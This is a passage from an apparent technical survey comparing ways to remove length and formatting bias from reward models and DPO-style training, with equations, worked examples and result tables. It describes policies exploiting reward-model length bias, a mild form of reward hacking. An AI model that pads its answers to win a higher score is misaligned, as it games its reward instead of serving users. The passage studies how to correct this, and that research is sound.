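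## Reward models trained or corrected to ignore length and formatting

If a reward model overrates long answers, the policy trained against it will tend to write longer answers, so many researchers try to correct the reward model. The corrections range from a fixed penalty per token to edits of the model's internal activations. Each relies on an assumption about how much of a long answer's higher score comes from bias. If that assumption is wrong, the correction also removes the reward for useful content, such as the warning about mixing bleach.

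### A fixed penalty

The crudest correction subtracts the same amount for every token or character in an answer:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,\text{len}(y)$$

The length penalty α is hard to choose. Singhal and colleagues based it on the spread of the rewards, and training succeeded on only one of their three datasets. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 per character as a baseline for its own method, so an extra 1,000 characters lowered an answer's score by one point. The effect of one point depends on the reward model, because the range of scores varies between models.

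Huang and colleagues checked this by having five chat models answer concisely, normally and at length, and measuring how much the win rates varied under each reward model. The penalty reduced the variation from 30.0% to 20.2% for the reward model FsfairX, but the same α was too small to change it for Eurus-RM-7B, where it stayed at 37.8%. They also used reward models to rank chat models. With InternLM2-7B, the same α made the ranking worse, lowering its correlation with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking from 0.893 to 0.718.

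### Two heads, one of them discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the correction into the reward model's training. An ordinary reward model has one final layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has two, a quality head r_Q and a length head r_L. The usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they have to score the winner above the loser. A second loss separates their roles:

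$$L_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,\text{len})\big|-\rho(r_L,\text{len})$$

Here ρ is the correlation within a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's scores are uncorrelated with length and the length head's scores are perfectly correlated with it. A third loss pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular, so that the heads use different parts of the representation. The length head can then fit the labels that length predicts, and the quality head can learn from the rest. Chen and colleagues discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

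ODIN is a reward model trained from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 22,065 human comparisons. The correlation between its quality score and answer length fell to −0.03, while its accuracy on held-out pairs was only slightly lower than an ordinary reward model's (69.2% versus 70.1%).

ODIN still tended to prefer longer answers, despite the near-zero correlation between its rewards and length. It agreed with the raters on 82.4% of pairs where they chose the longer answer, but on only 45.4% where they chose the shorter one. The raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN picked it about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation can miss a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt because it pools answers to different prompts.

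To compare policies fairly, Chen and colleagues trained many with different settings and looked for the best GPT-4 verdict at each average length. At 210 tokens or more, ODIN's policies did better than those from the ordinary reward model, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, even though the search for the ordinary model was larger and included length penalties. Eight students also compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three matched lengths, and preferred ODIN's at all three.

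Training with ODIN hardly changed knowledge scores. The ODIN policy whose answers averaged 230 tokens scored 49.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 49.8% for Vicuna. On TruthfulQA it scored 34.6%, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary policy and 32.7% for Vicuna.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang and colleagues' own method corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect a large set of answers with their scores, estimate the average score at each length, and subtract it. If r̂(len) is that average, the corrected margin between two answers is

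$$\Delta'=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat r(\text{len}(y_1))-\hat r(\text{len}(y_2))\big]$$

Local regression estimates r̂. For each length, it takes the answers closest in length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line through their scores. It then gives less weight to answers with unusual scores and repeats the fit. The resulting curve can rise steeply for short answers and flatten for long ones, which a fixed penalty can't match.

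Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the question about cut apples. The table shows the average score for answers of each length, and the last column shows the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character for comparison.

| Answer | Characters | Reward | Average at that length | Calibrated reward | Reward after fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 600 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
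| Long | 1,200 | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

Best-of-three sampling would pick the long answer using the original rewards, the medium one after the fixed penalty, and the short one after calibration. Calibration favors the short answer because it scores well above what this reward model usually gives answers of that length.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. The largest gain was 9.22 points and the largest loss was about one point. According to the paper's text, the 3.11-point gain came from a version that applies a fixed penalty first, but the paper's chart seems to show it for local regression alone. In that chart, the fixed penalty alone gained 2.18 points, about 70% as much. Huang and colleagues estimated the averages from the same answers they tested on, though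 without using the labels.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers in the dataset really are better, subtracting the average also removes some of the reward for quality. Huang and colleagues therefore include a constant for subtracting only part of the average. In the apples example, subtracting half the average would leave all three answers tied at 1.1, so the choice of constant can change which answer scores highest. The scored answers alone aren't enough to determine the right constant.

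### Fitting the bias during training

Zhao and colleagues also estimate a curve, but use it to retrain the reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. They then fit the curve by training a small neural network to predict the reward model's scores from answer length alone. They train the reward model further to rank pairs correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, updating the curve as the bias changes.

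The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly. A fixed penalty large enough for the first 100 tokens would therefore penalize longer answers too much, because the bias mostly stopped growing after that point.

This correction, which uses a fitted curve, reduced the preference for longer answers more than ODIN did. Zhao and colleagues compared both methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, where raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-7B imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer about 65% of the time, the versions with a length penalty or ODIN's two heads about 63%, and the version with the fitted curve 57%. Overall accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 70.5%, so the fitted curve brought the model close to the raters' rate with little or no loss.

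Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, impose a stricter condition. They sort answers into length bins and penalize any difference between the distributions of rewards in different bins:

$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two distributions differ in average, spread and shape. Wang and colleagues derive the condition from a causal argument. If changing only an answer's length never changed its reward, and length was unrelated to the answer's other qualities, rewards would be independent of length. They acknowledge that the reverse doesn't follow, so a reward model can meet the condition even if padding an answer changes its reward.

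A second version applies the penalty separately to winning and losing answers, so it penalizes only differences in reward between long and short winners, or between long and short losers. This seems better suited to data in which good answers tend to be longer, because winners as a group can still score higher than losers.

With Llama-3-8B and PPO, both versions outperformed a reward model with a length penalty, but the only evidence on length is plots of win rates against the SFT model. The tests with known answers examined a different bias, in which a topic such as food predicted a positive review. On Yelp reviews, both versions raised accuracy to above 94%. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, the first version raised average accuracy from 74% to 88%, but the second lowered it to 58%. This suggests that making rewards independent of a feature can remove useful information along with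 the bias.

### Training pairs that vary length and content separately

The methods so far infer the bias from answers that differ in many ways. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, create new answers in which only length or only content is meant to change. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o mini rewrites A as A′, which keeps A's meaning but is about as long as B. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, it probably preferred A for its length.

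Kim and colleagues make several such rewrites for each pair and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse the verdict. They tested 49,861 pairs, selected because the preferred answer was clearly longer, and 47% were biased by this definition. Each reversal becomes a training pair in which B beats A′. They also add pairs in which an answer beats a version of the same length with details removed or facts changed. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

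The label on the first kind of pair is a weak point because it comes from the reward model's reversed verdict, and no person has confirmed that B is better than A′. B may win only because the rewrite dropped something useful. An automatic classifier checked whether rewrites kept the original meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them.

After retraining, a 3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with Chatbot Arena voters on 49.3% of pairs in which they had chosen a much shorter answer, up from 24.9%. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, with chat falling from 71.8% to 49.1% and safety rising from 33.4% to 52.9%. Nearly all the scores moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The retraining removed a strong length bias, but these scores don't show that the model learned to judge content instead.

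The policy still improved on the one trained with PPO against the original reward model. Its answers were 45% shorter, its raw win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The SFT model's answers were about as long as the original policy's but won less often. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from cutting text that added nothing, and a reward model can encourage that without being good at recognizing correct answers.

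### Editing the reward model's activations

Recent corrections change how a finished reward model processes an answer. Before its final layer produces a score, the model represents the answer as a vector of numbers h. Fein and colleagues average these vectors for padded correct solutions to mathematics problems and for concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction p of length one. They then remove the part of each vector that lies along p:

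$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With a linear final layer, this adjusts the score in proportion to how strongly the answer resembles the padded examples. Unlike a length penalty, it can raise scores as well as lower them. On RewardBench2, it reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 for the old DeBERTa model. For a Skywork model that had penalized padding too heavily, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

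Fein and colleagues also tested whether the edit improves the choice among 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the edit reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. It did better on both measures than the calibration of Huang and colleagues, which removes an average taken across prompts. On grade-school mathematics, the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. However, Fein and colleagues derived a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts for the AlpacaEval test, so one direction may not work for every kind of question.

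In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for neurons in the reward model whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores an answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median value. The edited neurons make up fewer than 2% of the total, and most are in the early layers.

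The edit barely reduced length bias. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. Policies trained on the edited model's labels wrote answers about as long as before. Their length-controlled win rates still rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points, so any improvement in the labels seems not to have come from a weaker preference for length.

### Corrections for formatting

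Zhang and colleagues removed formatted examples from the training data, but some preference for formatting remained. To correct this, they use two heads, as ODIN does, so that one can absorb the formatting signal.

Huang and colleagues' calibration can also correct for formatting instead of length. They counted the headers, lists and bold strings in each answer and subtracted the average reward for that count, which raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length gave a larger gain, which they take as a sign that length bias is more widespread. The two gains probably overlap, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

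Shinoda and colleagues' results provide little evidence about bold text. Accuracy didn't change on pairs where the better answer had less bold, but the reported values of 66.67% and 100% suggest that this group contained only a handful of pairs. Most of the evidence on formatting concerns how reward models score existing answers. Researchers have tested how a correction affects the policy much more thoroughly for length than for formatting.

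### Which corrections keep the gain

The table compares each corrected reward model with an uncorrected one used in the same training or selection process. The quality column leaves out win rates and other scores from AI judges.

| Method | What it changes | Models | Effect on length | Effect on quality | Missing from the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, as tested by Huang and colleagues | Finished scores | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Answers 17–37% shorter | Average of eight benchmarks up 1.2–2.0 points | Human verdicts, raw win rates |
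| Two heads, by Chen and colleagues | Reward-model training | Vicuna-7B | Compared at matched lengths | MMLU flat, TruthfulQA up 0.7 points; students preferred it | Formatting of answers |
| Calibration, by Huang and colleagues | Finished scores | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Answers 15–24% shorter | Average of eight benchmarks up 0.9–3.0 points | Human verdicts, raw win rates |
| Fitted curve, by Zhao and colleagues | Reward-model training | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Answers 29–31% shorter with DPO | IFEval up 1.6 points for both | Human verdicts, factual accuracy |
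| Matched distributions, by Wang and colleagues | Reward-model training | Llama-3-8B | Shorter answers ranked higher | None reported for length | Tests with known answers |
| Rewritten pairs, by Kim and colleagues | Training data | OpenLLaMA-3B | Answers 45% shorter | Reward-model accuracy near chance | Policy accuracy on known answers |
| Removed direction, by Fein and colleagues | Activations | Five reward models | Within-prompt correlation down from 0.10 to 0.04 | Mathematics accuracy up 0.7 points with best-of-64 | Policies trained on the corrected rewards |
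| Edited neurons, by Shinoda and colleagues | Activations | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Almost none | RewardBench accuracy up 0.1–0.2 points | Human verdicts |

In the length experiments that included tests with known answers, no correction clearly made policies worse, but the improvements were small. In Huang and colleagues' runs, ordinary DPO lowered the average score on eight benchmarks by 1.8 to 8.4 points, and calibrating the rewards reduced the loss to between 0.8 and 5.4 points.

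Shinoda and colleagues repeated some of those runs with the same calibration and also reported raw win rates, which show how much of the gain remains when answers don't get longer. Ordinary DPO with FsfairX raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's raw win rate from 32.1% to 49.7%, while its average answer grew from 1,968 to 2,368 characters. With calibrated rewards, its win rate rose to 47.1%, about 85% of the gain from ordinary DPO, and its answers averaged 1,929 characters. Gemma-2-9B's win rate rose from 40.2% to 58.6% with ordinary DPO and to 51.3% with calibrated rewards, so it kept about 60% of the gain with answers of nearly their original length.

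These shares come from policies whose answers had the original average length, so they don't depend on a regression's prediction. As with the length-controlled win rates, length explains more of Gemma's gain than Llama's. Length may account for less than the missing 15% and 39%, because calibration can also mislabel pairs in which the longer answer is better. On RM-Bench, calibration cut FsfairX's accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6% where the correct answer was more elaborate than the incorrect one.

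The fixed penalty produced the clearest case of answers becoming shorter but worse. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, it shortened Gemma's answers to 1,400 characters, below the 1,507 from before DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8% to 61.5%, but the raw win rate fell from 57.2% to 50.0%, and the average MT-Bench grade fell from 8.01 to 7.84. Both falls could partly reflect the judges' preference for longer answers, but Gemma's MT-Bench grade was now no better than before DPO.

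In experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, policies wrote much shorter answers and their raw win rates still rose. With the fitted curve, Qwen2.5-7B's answers shrank from 254 to 174 tokens while its raw win rate against the SFT model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. Length is unlikely to explain this improvement, because a judge that favours length would have penalised the shorter answers. The improvement may not carry over to every setup, since Kim and colleagues' own version of ODIN shortened answers but won less often than the SFT model.

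## Preference optimization with built-in length control

DPO has no separate reward model to correct when answers get too long, so researchers change the loss instead, usually by adjusting how it accounts for the number of tokens in each answer. Their experiments help show how much of the lengthening comes from the objective rather than the data, and whether a policy that writes shorter answers keeps its gains from DPO.

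### Why DPO makes answers longer

Preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer than rejected ones, but sometimes only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which the average difference was 5% to 8%. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in Reddit summaries. After ordinary DPO on these data, Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long as the ones it had trained on.

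Part of the amplification comes from DPO's implied reward, which adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose training has changed the probabilities of two answers to the question about cut apples as follows.

| Answer | Tokens | Average log-ratio per token | Sum of log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Long | 120 | 0.04 | 4.8 |

Training has raised the average log-probability per token more for the short answer, but the total increase is larger for the long one. With β at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.30 for the short answer and 0.48 for the long one, which corresponds to a 54% preference for the long answer. If the labels favour the long answer, DPO can fit them through tiny increases in the probability of many tokens, including filler.

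The same sum appears in the gradient. If Δ is DPO's margin between the two implied rewards, each pair changes the policy by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

Each logarithm in the brackets is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms and usually a larger update. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead explains the imbalance by showing that the loss is steeper with respect to an answer's probability when that probability is small, as it is for long answers. This steepness doesn't make the updates to the model's weights larger, because a given change in the weights moves a small probability by a proportionally smaller amount. The two factors cancel, so the imbalance comes from the number of tokens.

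In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the training objective matters even when the data stay the same. They used two sets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each set with ordinary DPO and with SamPO, their variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. Before training, the model averaged 49.7% on five tests with known answers. Ordinary DPO raised this to 51.0% when the preferred answers were longer but lowered it to 40.6% when they were shorter, and in the latter case the IFEval score for following instructions fell to 6%. SamPO scored 50.8% with longer preferred answers and 49.7% with shorter ones.

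The collapse may have happened because every rejected answer in the second set was longer than the chosen one, so most of each ordinary DPO update made text less probable. Lu and colleagues emphasize instead that DPO underestimates the reward of short winners and gives them less weight. But in their gradient formula, the factor σ(−Δ) grows as the margin shrinks, so underestimating the reward of short winners would increase their weight through that factor. The number of tokens in the formula's bracketed terms seems a better explanation.

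Park and colleagues add that the problem is hard to see in the training data. DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy wrote itself. Part of this link is automatic, because a policy tends to generate tokens that training has made more probable. The log-ratios of those tokens are positive on average, so their sum tends to grow as the answer gets longer.

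### Charging for each token

The most direct remedy, length-regularized DPO or R-DPO, starts with a reward from which Park and colleagues subtract a cost α for every token. The policy then maximizes the average of r(x, y) − α|y|, minus the usual KL penalty, where |y| is the number of tokens. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

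with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the original reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting the rewards of both answers into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the last term and leaves

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha|y^+|-\alpha|y^-|\big)$$

The plus sign in front of the winner's length is correct and matches the paper, even though it seems to give long winners a bonus instead of a penalty. The reward r explains the raters' choice, including the effect of length. If the winner is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from the pair.

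The length term doesn't depend on the policy, so its only effect on the gradient is to change the weight from σ(−Δ) to σ(−Δ − α|y⁺| + α|y⁻|). At the start of training Δ is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If α is 0.01 and one answer is 90 tokens longer than the other, as in the apples example, the weight falls to 0.29 when the longer answer is preferred and rises to 0.71 when the shorter one is. With α at 0.05, a pair whose longer answer is preferred would have only about 2% of its ordinary weight.

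Park and colleagues tested R-DPO with Pythia-2.8B on 256 prompts per task. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The length term shortened answers considerably. Win rates rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically clear.

Their abstract claims an improvement of up to 20% in win rates "when controlling for length". That figure comes from comparing regularized policies with ordinary DPO policies that wrote equally short answers because they trained under a much stronger KL penalty. The stronger penalty also kept those policies from improving in other ways, so the comparison doesn't mean the length term adds 20 points to a well-chosen DPO run. The comparison does show that a policy can move far from its starting model and win more often without writing longer answers.

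On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked then, but length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length term, answers hardly grew and the win rate rose throughout two epochs. It ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO exploits length first and never learns the harder features of good answers.

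### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, replaces the sum with an average and drops the starting model from the loss:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The margin γ sets how far the preferred answer's score has to exceed the rejected answer's. At a lead of exactly γ, the loss gives the preferred answer only a 50% probability of winning, so training keeps widening the gap after the preferred answer has moved ahead.

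SimPO has no starting model to divide by, so it uses plain log-probabilities, which are negative. If the short apples answer averages −1.0 per token and the long one −0.8, their sums are −30 and −96. The short answer now has the higher sum and the long one has the higher average, the reverse of what happened with log-ratios. Training on the sum would have to raise the probability of long winners greatly to lift them above short losers.

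Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the average. For the Mistral-7B model they had fine-tuned themselves, answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, answers became slightly shorter without the average, but the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. Averaging therefore improved both models, but the improvement in Mistral-7B-Instruct did not come from shorter answers.

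Each cell in the table gives the results for ordinary DPO, R-DPO and SimPO, in that order. Win rates are on AlpacaEval, and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

| Starting model | Characters per answer | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1,477 / 1,335 / 1,868 | 12.5 / 12.8 / 20.8 | 15.1 / 17.4 / 21.5 | 21.8 / 18.1 / 22.2 |
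| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,808 / 1,784 / 2,193 | 24.9 / 24.5 / 34.8 | 26.8 / 27.3 / 32.1 | 40.3 / 37.0 / 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1,585 / 1,529 / 1,795 | 15.5 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 18.2 / 17.6 / 22.0 | 38.7 / 39.3 / 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,883 / 1,854 / 1,825 | 37.9 / 37.8 / 40.5 | 40.3 / 41.1 / 44.7 | 49.8 / 43.9 / 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better labels | 2,000 / 1,933 / 1,777 | 47.5 / 45.8 / 47.5 | 48.2 / 48.0 / 53.7 | 54.5 / 53.0 / 55.7 |

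R-DPO shortened answers for all four starting models, by at most 10%, and its win rates stayed close to ordinary DPO's. SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate for all four, but for three of them it made answers 13% to 26% longer than ordinary DPO's, so describing it as a way to shorten answers is misleading. SimPO's averaging stops the objective from amplifying length, but longer answers are still preferred in the training data, and a long answer can have a high average if it contains many predictable words.

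Meng and colleagues say SimPO shows "minimal length exploitation". They argue that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, but for Mistral-7B-Instruct it is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. They say SimPO's answers on Arena-Hard were only about 5% longer than DPO's, but their figures show 11% for the fine-tuned Mistral model and 25% for the fine-tuned Llama model.

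SimPO's higher length-adjusted scores may still reflect better answers. In one published example, a user asks how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model lists six signs, while the SimPO model sorts its advice under three headings with bullet points below each. Meng and colleagues find the SimPO answer easier to follow. Many AI judges also favour this kind of layout, and the length adjustment doesn't correct for that.

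The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of length. With better labels, SimPO matched ordinary DPO's raw win rate with answers that were 11% shorter. Its length-controlled win rate was 5.5 points higher because it won as often with shorter answers.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

SamPO uses DPO's per-token log-ratios but sums them over the same number of tokens for both answers. If the preferred answer has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 30, it picks 30 of the preferred answer's tokens at random and ignores the rest for that update. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging each answer's log-ratios and multiplying by the pair's average length. With Tülu 2 13B, this gave shorter answers than sampling did (283 tokens against 339) but a lower length-controlled win rate (14.5% against 17.6%).

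LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter answer. If ℓ is that length, an answer's log-probability becomes

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\le \ell}\log p_i+\alpha\sum_{i>\ell}\log p_i$$

where p_i is the probability of token i given the text before it. This α lies between 0 and 1 and is not R-DPO's cost per token. At 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at 0 it ignores everything past the cut-off. With α at 0.3, the 90 extra tokens of the long apples answer would count as 27.

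SamPO is as likely to sample the last sentence of an answer as the first, whereas LD-DPO always gives less weight to the last part of the longer answer. If the longer of two cleaning guides is better because it ends with a warning against mixing bleach and ammonia, a model trained with LD-DPO learns less from that warning.

Liu and colleagues report that LD-DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than ordinary DPO's and scored higher. They trained Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback, starting from both fine-tuned base models and finished chat models. Their main AlpacaEval measure is the length-controlled win rate, which does not directly show whether the raw win rate also increased.

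Lu and colleagues published both kinds of win rate and the average over five tests with known answers. Each cell below gives the result for Tülu 2 13B, then for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Tokens per answer | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 / 421 | 5.1 / 22.6 | 10.0 / 22.9 | 49.7 / 61.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 372 / 422 | 10.7 / 23.3 | 15.0 / 23.2 | 52.8 / 62.8 |
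| R-DPO | 250 / 377 | 7.5 / 24.0 | 13.4 / 27.4 | 52.6 / 61.8 |
| SimPO | 336 / 375 | 5.2 / 26.8 | 7.8 / 31.3 | 50.5 / 64.1 |
| SamPO | 339 / 375 | 11.8 / 29.0 | 17.6 / 32.0 | 53.0 / 64.2 |

The R-DPO run on Tülu is the most useful for separating the gain due to length from the rest, because its answers ended up slightly shorter than the starting model's. Measured in log-odds, it kept about half of ordinary DPO's gain in raw win rate and about 70% of the gain in length-controlled win rate. It also kept more than 90% of the gain in accuracy. Most of ordinary DPO's gain in this model's test scores evidently didn't depend on longer answers, but a good part of its gain in win rate did.

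SamPO did better than ordinary DPO on every measure in the table, but it only partly restrained length. With Tülu, its answers were 9% shorter than ordinary DPO's but 29% longer than the starting model's. With Llama, ordinary DPO hadn't lengthened answers, so there was no inflation to remove. Bu and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that some combinations of model and data produced no length exploitation.

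SamPO raised Llama's accuracy by about 1.4 points more than ordinary DPO did, and most of the difference came from IFEval. SimPO's advantage over ordinary DPO came entirely from IFEval, since its average on the other four tests was slightly lower than DPO's. IFEval includes instructions about length and layout, so a model that writes more compactly may pass more of its checks without knowing more or reasoning better.

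Human evaluations are rarer. Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen1.5 with about 480,000 preference pairs, and 30 annotators marked its answers as acceptable or incorrect. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after ordinary DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. On logic and mathematics questions, the share was 73.3% after ordinary DPO and 83.6% after SamPO. These results are good evidence of a substantive gain, but the published table gives no answer lengths, so they don't show that brevity contributed to it.

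### When the short answer is too short

Removing length from the objective can also make answers too short. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with each method on the Anthropic dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the SFT model's. Ordinary DPO won 74% of its comparisons, and its answers averaged 250 tokens. SamPO won 83% and averaged 113 tokens. SimPO won 79%, but its answers averaged fewer than 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred answer in the data offered to send some links, while the SimPO model replied only "Sure!".

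A judge with a simple length bias would have rejected such replies. GPT-4 may have preferred them because the SFT model's answers were poor, or because a two-way choice doesn't allow the judge to mark both answers as bad. Either way, a high win rate for short answers doesn't prove that they contain what the user needed.

The results for summarization were the opposite. SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens, were sometimes ungrammatical, and won only 33% of comparisons. SamPO won 66% and ordinary DPO won 61%, but SamPO's summaries were longer, averaging 70 tokens compared with DPO's 54. A method's effect on length therefore depends on the task as well as the loss.

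### How much depends on tuning, data and the benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from people proposing one of the competing methods. Lu and colleagues found that SimPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than the untrained Tülu model, but they kept nearly all training settings the same across methods. Meng and colleagues had found that the best learning rate differs between methods and greatly affects the result, so SimPO's poor score may be due to poor tuning rather than the method itself.

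Their own search was also unequal, since the published ranges allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for ordinary DPO. If scores varied between settings only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best of 48 rather than the best of 12 would add about 0.6 points. That is much less than SimPO's length-controlled advantage of 3.8 to 6.4 points, but as large as some of the differences between R-DPO and ordinary DPO. The smallest R-DPO penalty they tried was also five times the largest one in the main dialogue comparison by Park and colleagues, so a milder penalty might have done better.

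The tests of LD-DPO were more uneven. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1.0, but used one penalty for R-DPO and one margin for SimPO across all models. Meng and colleagues had needed margins from 0.3 to 1.6 for different models. A method tested at ten settings can score higher than methods tested at one, even if it is no better.

Training data can matter more than the choice of loss. Lu and colleagues downloaded the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that Meng and colleagues had trained with SimPO and measured a length-controlled win rate of 43.4%, close to the original 44.7%. Their own SimPO run from the same starting model reached only 31.3%. Since their evaluation nearly reproduced the original score, the 12-point gap must come from training. Meng and colleagues had used fresh answers from the model itself, while Lu and colleagues used the original UltraFeedback pairs. This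 gap is larger than any difference between SimPO and ordinary DPO in the first table.

The measured difference between SimPO and other methods depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and ordinary DPO had identical average grades for all four starting models. Meng and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench having only 80 questions and grading each answer separately. On Arena-Hard, which had no length adjustment, contrastive preference optimization sometimes beat SimPO, with answers about 50% longer than SimPO's.

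Mathematics scores depend even more on how the test is run. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 68.7% to 50.7%, and that ordinary DPO lowered it to 49.8%. When Lu and colleagues tested the public SimPO model against its starting model, the score fell only from 75.1% to 72.9%. One group showed the model five worked examples before each question and the other showed it eight, and the prompt formatting may also have differed. Much of the apparent loss could be a failure to answer in the form the test expected.

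Tuning for a chat benchmark can reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Meng and colleagues added a term to SimPO's loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, the model's score on the GSM8K math benchmark rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

Public votes provide some evidence that SimPO's gains extend beyond an AI judge's scores. A version of Gemma-2-9B-it trained with SimPO ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena in September 2024, compared with 36th for the original. The comparison did not include a version trained with ordinary DPO, so the votes are stronger evidence for preference training in general than for SimPO's treatment of length.

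### Division by length in reinforcement learning

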